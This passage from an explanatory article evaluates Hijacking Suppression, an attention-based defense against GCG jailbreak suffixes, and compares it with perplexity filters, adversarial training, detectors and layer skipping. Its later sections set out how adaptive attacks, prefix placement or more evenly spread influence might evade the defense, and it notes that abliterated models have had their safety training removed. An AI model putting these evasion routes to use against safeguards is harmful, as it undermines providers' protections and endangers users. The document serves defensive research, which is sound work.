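The filter's main drawback is for people who don't write in English. When the researchers translated 300 plainly worded harmful requests into other languages, the filter rejected 69% of the Finnish versions and 29% of the German ones, against 0.3% of the English originals. It would presumably reject harmless Finnish messages about as often. Hijacking Suppression doesn't rely on a built-in standard for normal text, so it shouldn't have this problem, although AlpacaEval and MMLU, the benchmarks used to measure how much it reduces the model's performance, are in English.

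The filter also does little against fluent jailbreaks. PAIR, an attack that produces readable prompts, succeeded on 13% of requests on average with or without it. In this study, fluent attacks were much weaker than the best search-based ones even without the filter, so this limitation matters less to a provider than it might seem.

Hijacking Suppression probably shares this weakness, because handmade jailbreaks had much lower dominance scores than GCG suffixes, which leaves less for suppression to remove. The two defenses therefore overlap a good deal. For a provider that already filters by perplexity, suppression should add most against suffixes that get past the filter and still hijack the template tokens. The June 2025 experiments did not test such suffixes separately.

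### Training the model against attacks

In adversarial training, a developer collects or generates attacks and trains the model further until it refuses them. This changes the weights, so the protection stays with the model wherever it runs. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can simply leave Hijacking Suppression out, but would have to do some work to remove what the model learned in training. (People do this work. "Abliterated" models are chat models whose safety training someone has removed or disabled.)

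*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) describes training-based defenses as resource-intensive and in need of continual updates as jailbreaks change. Hijacking Suppression needs no training, though someone still has to check its settings on each new model.

Adversarial training can also fail on attacks that differ from those in the training set. Llama 3.1 may be an example, since Boreiko and colleagues suspect that Meta trained it against gibberish. GCG succeeded on 36% of requests against the older Llama-2-7B but only 10% against Llama-3.1-8B, while the success rate of PRS, a stronger search-based attack, rose from 82% to 97%. The two models differ in many respects besides any adversarial training, so this comparison is only suggestive. But a developer who tested only with GCG would have thought the newer model much safer.

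### Detecting hijacking instead of weakening it

The second defense in Promptfoo's entry uses the same signal as Hijacking Suppression, but to detect attacks. The provider first runs a set of harmless prompts and a set of attacks through the model and finds the roughly 2% of attention heads that differ most between the two sets (about four of the 208 heads in Gemma2-2B). For each new message, the detector computes how much of those heads' output at the final template tokens comes from the user's text. If this dominance score is high, the provider blocks the message.

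The detector doesn't change the model's computation, so a harmless message that passes gets the same answer it would have got without the detector. This is an advantage over suppression, which slightly changes the computation on every prompt. But calibrating the detector requires examples of attacks, and a false alarm denies the user an answer. If a service receives a million messages a day, 100 of them attacks, and the detector flags 1% of harmless messages, it would block about 10,000 harmless messages a day to catch at most 100 attacks.

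A provider could use the detector to decide when to switch suppression on. A false alarm would then only slightly change the answer, and the other 99% of harmless messages would get their usual answers. But the combination adds less protection than it seems to against an attacker who knows about both defenses, because a suffix with low dominance and unremarkable attention scores would evade both.

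*Attention Tracker* applies a similar idea to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model processes for a user. When an injection succeeds, certain attention heads shift their focus from the original instruction to the injected one. The detector checks for this drop in attention to the original instruction, without training or an extra run of the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues' detector instead checks for a rise in the influence of the user's text.

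Other detectors look for signs of harm rather than signs of attack. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) studied successful jailbreaks of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B from several kinds of attack, including GCG. They found that the attacks suppress certain early-layer heads that normally contribute to refusal, but that other heads in the middle layers still respond strongly to the harmful content. Their detector uses many such signals and needs no training. They report competitive detection overall and strong robustness to attacks. In principle, such a detector can also catch a fluent jailbreak or a harmful request with no jailbreak attached, even if neither produces unusual dominance.

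This finding can be consistent with hijacking, even though hijacking nearly eliminates the request's own contribution to the last template token. The suffix's contribution includes whatever its tokens have taken in from the request. Yin and colleagues found that the persistent heads respond even more strongly to the tokens that the attack adds. If the same holds for GCG suffixes on Gemma, some of the strong connections that Hijacking Suppression weakens carry a signal that the request is harmful as well as a signal to comply. The signal to comply must have the larger effect overall, since weakening those connections reduced attack success. But a ranking that could distinguish the two signals should do better than one based on attention scores.

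Reading activations requires the same access to the model's internals as suppression, so a provider that can do one could usually do the other. In a separate entry on work by Yin and colleagues, Promptfoo recommends combining a model's own refusals with independent moderation of inputs and outputs.

### Skipping whole layers

Some other defenses also alter the model's computation as it runs. Attention Sharpening and AttentionSwitch are the most similar to Hijacking Suppression, though they adjust attention in different ways. Kadali and Papalexakis intervene much more coarsely. They train a small classifier for each layer to distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts using the model's internal representations. When a new prompt arrives, the model skips the layers where the signs of a jailbreak are strongest.

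Skipping layers blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts on an abliterated version of Llama-3.1-8B and preserved normal behavior on 94% of harmless prompts. It also saves some computation. Because the model's safety training had been removed, it had little ability to refuse, so the method probably worked by disrupting the harmful answer rather than restoring a refusal. Hijacking Suppression should do little for such a model, because it depends on a trained refusal.

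The loss on 6% of harmless prompts would be large for a commercial service. It isn't comparable with Hijacking Suppression's loss on MMLU, because a changed answer isn't necessarily wrong. The classifiers also learn from known jailbreaks, and Kadali and Papalexakis expect better coverage to require training on more kinds of attack, so the method needs some of the same upkeep as adversarial training.

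### Old attacks and new ones

When GCG searches for a suffix against an undefended model, it doesn't penalize improbable word pairs or very high attention scores, so the suffixes it finds may have these features even if the attack doesn't need them. A defense that targets such a feature can then stop nearly every existing suffix, even if new suffixes without the feature would work almost as well.

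A perplexity filter can be much less effective against attacks adapted to it than against old suffixes. Boreiko and colleagues adapted the attacks to their filter and ran them on ten models. The filter had reduced the original GCG attack's success rate to practically zero, but the adapted version succeeded on 24% of requests on average, about a seventh less than the 28% GCG achieved without the filter. Adapted PRS succeeded on 82%, compared with 89% without the filter. On Gemma2-2B, one of the models in the Hijacking Suppression test, adapted GCG succeeded on 30%, compared with 32% without the filter.

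The filter still helped with a stricter cutoff, which mostly kept PRS below 25% on Llama-2-7B but would reject 5% of normal text. A provider could similarly tighten Hijacking Suppression by shrinking more than 1% of the vectors or shrinking them further, though this would presumably make the model less useful.

The same study gives a reason to measure the attacker's effort along with the success rate. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, the filter cut PRS's success rate from 90% to 62%. A filter based on the model's own probability estimates also allowed 62%, but the attack then needed about 4.5 times as much computation. A researcher with a small budget might have run out of compute before the attack reached 62% and concluded that the second filter was safer.

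*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) broke 12 defenses with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Hijacking Suppression works differently from the prompting and training defenses in that study, so this result doesn't show that it would fail too. But the result does make the 9% to 24% of attacks that still succeeded against it look more worrying. Many of the broken defenses had near-perfect results against old attacks, whereas an attacker facing Hijacking Suppression could start from suffixes that already get through.

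Attackers can easily learn how the defense works, because Ben-Tov and colleagues published the procedure and the code. Anyone can also run the tested models with suppression switched on. A company that keeps its weights private would be harder to attack directly, but suffixes made to survive suppression on open models might transfer to its model, as ordinary GCG suffixes have done.

### What an attacker would have to give up

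Ben-Tov and colleagues deliberately strengthened hijacking while searching for suffixes, so an attacker can influence it and could perhaps weaken it too. Weakening it would help the attacker only if a suffix with weaker or less concentrated influence can still jailbreak the model.

The argument for the defense is that hijacking may be what makes suffixes strong. The blocking experiment, the gain in universality from stronger hijacking, and the weakening of suffix sinks in *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* all suggest this. If strong suffixes need concentrated attention, an attacker who avoids it will get suffixes that work on fewer requests, and may have to run a new search for each request. That would help providers even if every attack remained possible.

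Hijacking Suppression would help much less against someone who wants the answer to one particular question. This attacker doesn't need a suffix that works on many requests, and can spend a long time searching for one that works once. The adapted GCG attacks on the perplexity filter ran a separate search for each request in this way.

The case against the defense is that universality could have sources other than hijacking, since its correlation with hijacking strength was only moderate. Ben-Tov and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only GCG suffixes, did most of their analysis on one model and did not examine the MLP layers, where a suffix might produce effects that a study of attention would miss.

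The 2026 study of BERT safety classifiers traced the signal behind GCG attacks to the MLP layers. This is limited evidence for another route, because in a chat model the signal would still have to travel through attention to reach the template tokens. But if the MLPs build up a strong enough signal at the suffix, connections with modest attention scores could deliver it, and Hijacking Suppression would leave those connections unchanged.

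The fixed quota of 1% makes this more of a concern. In the earlier 30-token example, the defense shrinks 312 connections, while the suffix has 20,800. If the suffix's influence were spread evenly over those 20,800, the defense could remove at most about 1.4% of it. Suppression works on real GCG suffixes because their influence is far from even. It is an open question whether a search can find an effective suffix whose influence is spread much more evenly.

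The strongest hint that attackers have another route comes from work on where adversarial tokens are placed. Promptfoo's *Token Position Jailbreak* summarizes a 2026 study in which attacks often worked better with the optimized string before the request instead of after it. These prefixes often receive little attention in the deeper layers but still succeed. One explanation is that a prefix, unlike a suffix, can change how the model represents the request. The request's tokens may then pass the altered information to the template tokens through connections that can look ordinary. Even a defense that blocked every connection from the prefix to the template tokens would not stop this.

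So at least some GCG-type attacks probably don't need the kind of hijacking that Ben-Tov and colleagues measured. But the study of placement didn't test Hijacking Suppression, and attention that is low in the deeper layers could still be high in earlier ones, where suppression also applies.

Yin and colleagues raised compliance with normally refused requests from 0% to over 95% by intervening on eight heads, out of about a thousand in each model. They describe this as a sufficient way past refusal and do not claim that real attacks use only this one. The result still suggests that an attack may have to influence only a few heads. The relevant connections could be strong enough to prevent a refusal but too weak to rank in the top 1% by attention score.

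An attacker who evades suppression would probably give something up, particularly in how many requests a single suffix works on. That loss seems unlikely to prevent the attack, because close relatives of the attack appear to succeed with little attention in the deeper layers.

### A test with the defense switched on

In the missing experiment, researchers would run two sets of suffix searches on the same models with the same amount of computation, one with Hijacking Suppression switched off and one with it on. They would then try all the suffixes on the defended models, using requests that neither set of searches had seen. The June 2025 test covers only suffixes found with the defense off.

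According to Nasr and colleagues, one standard GCG run makes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 short queries. A hundred suffixes would take about 26 million queries, which is easily feasible on a model as small as Gemma2-2B.

Testing Hijacking Suppression against GCG alone would not be enough, because Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks unreliable, and a failed search might only mean the search was weak. They also used other automated methods and an online competition with more than 500 participants, and they count a defense as broken if any one approach succeeds. A fair test of Hijacking Suppression would include several kinds of attack, place the adversarial string in different parts of the prompt, and report how the attack success rate changes as the attacker's budget grows.

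It should also repeat the usefulness measurements at every setting. Otherwise the researchers could respond to a successful attack by suppressing more connections and never notice that the model had become worse at ordinary tasks.

If the new suffixes did no better than the old ones despite a serious effort, that would be good evidence for the defense. If they worked on the request they were made for but rarely on others, hijacking would look necessary for universality, and suppression would mainly hinder attackers who want to reuse one suffix across many requests. If they became universal again, their dominance scores before suppression would help show why. Low scores would mean that the search had found a way to make suffixes universal without hijacking. Scores even higher than those of the old suffixes would mean that it had made the suffix's signals so strong that a tenth of them was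 enough, and a provider could try a smaller β.
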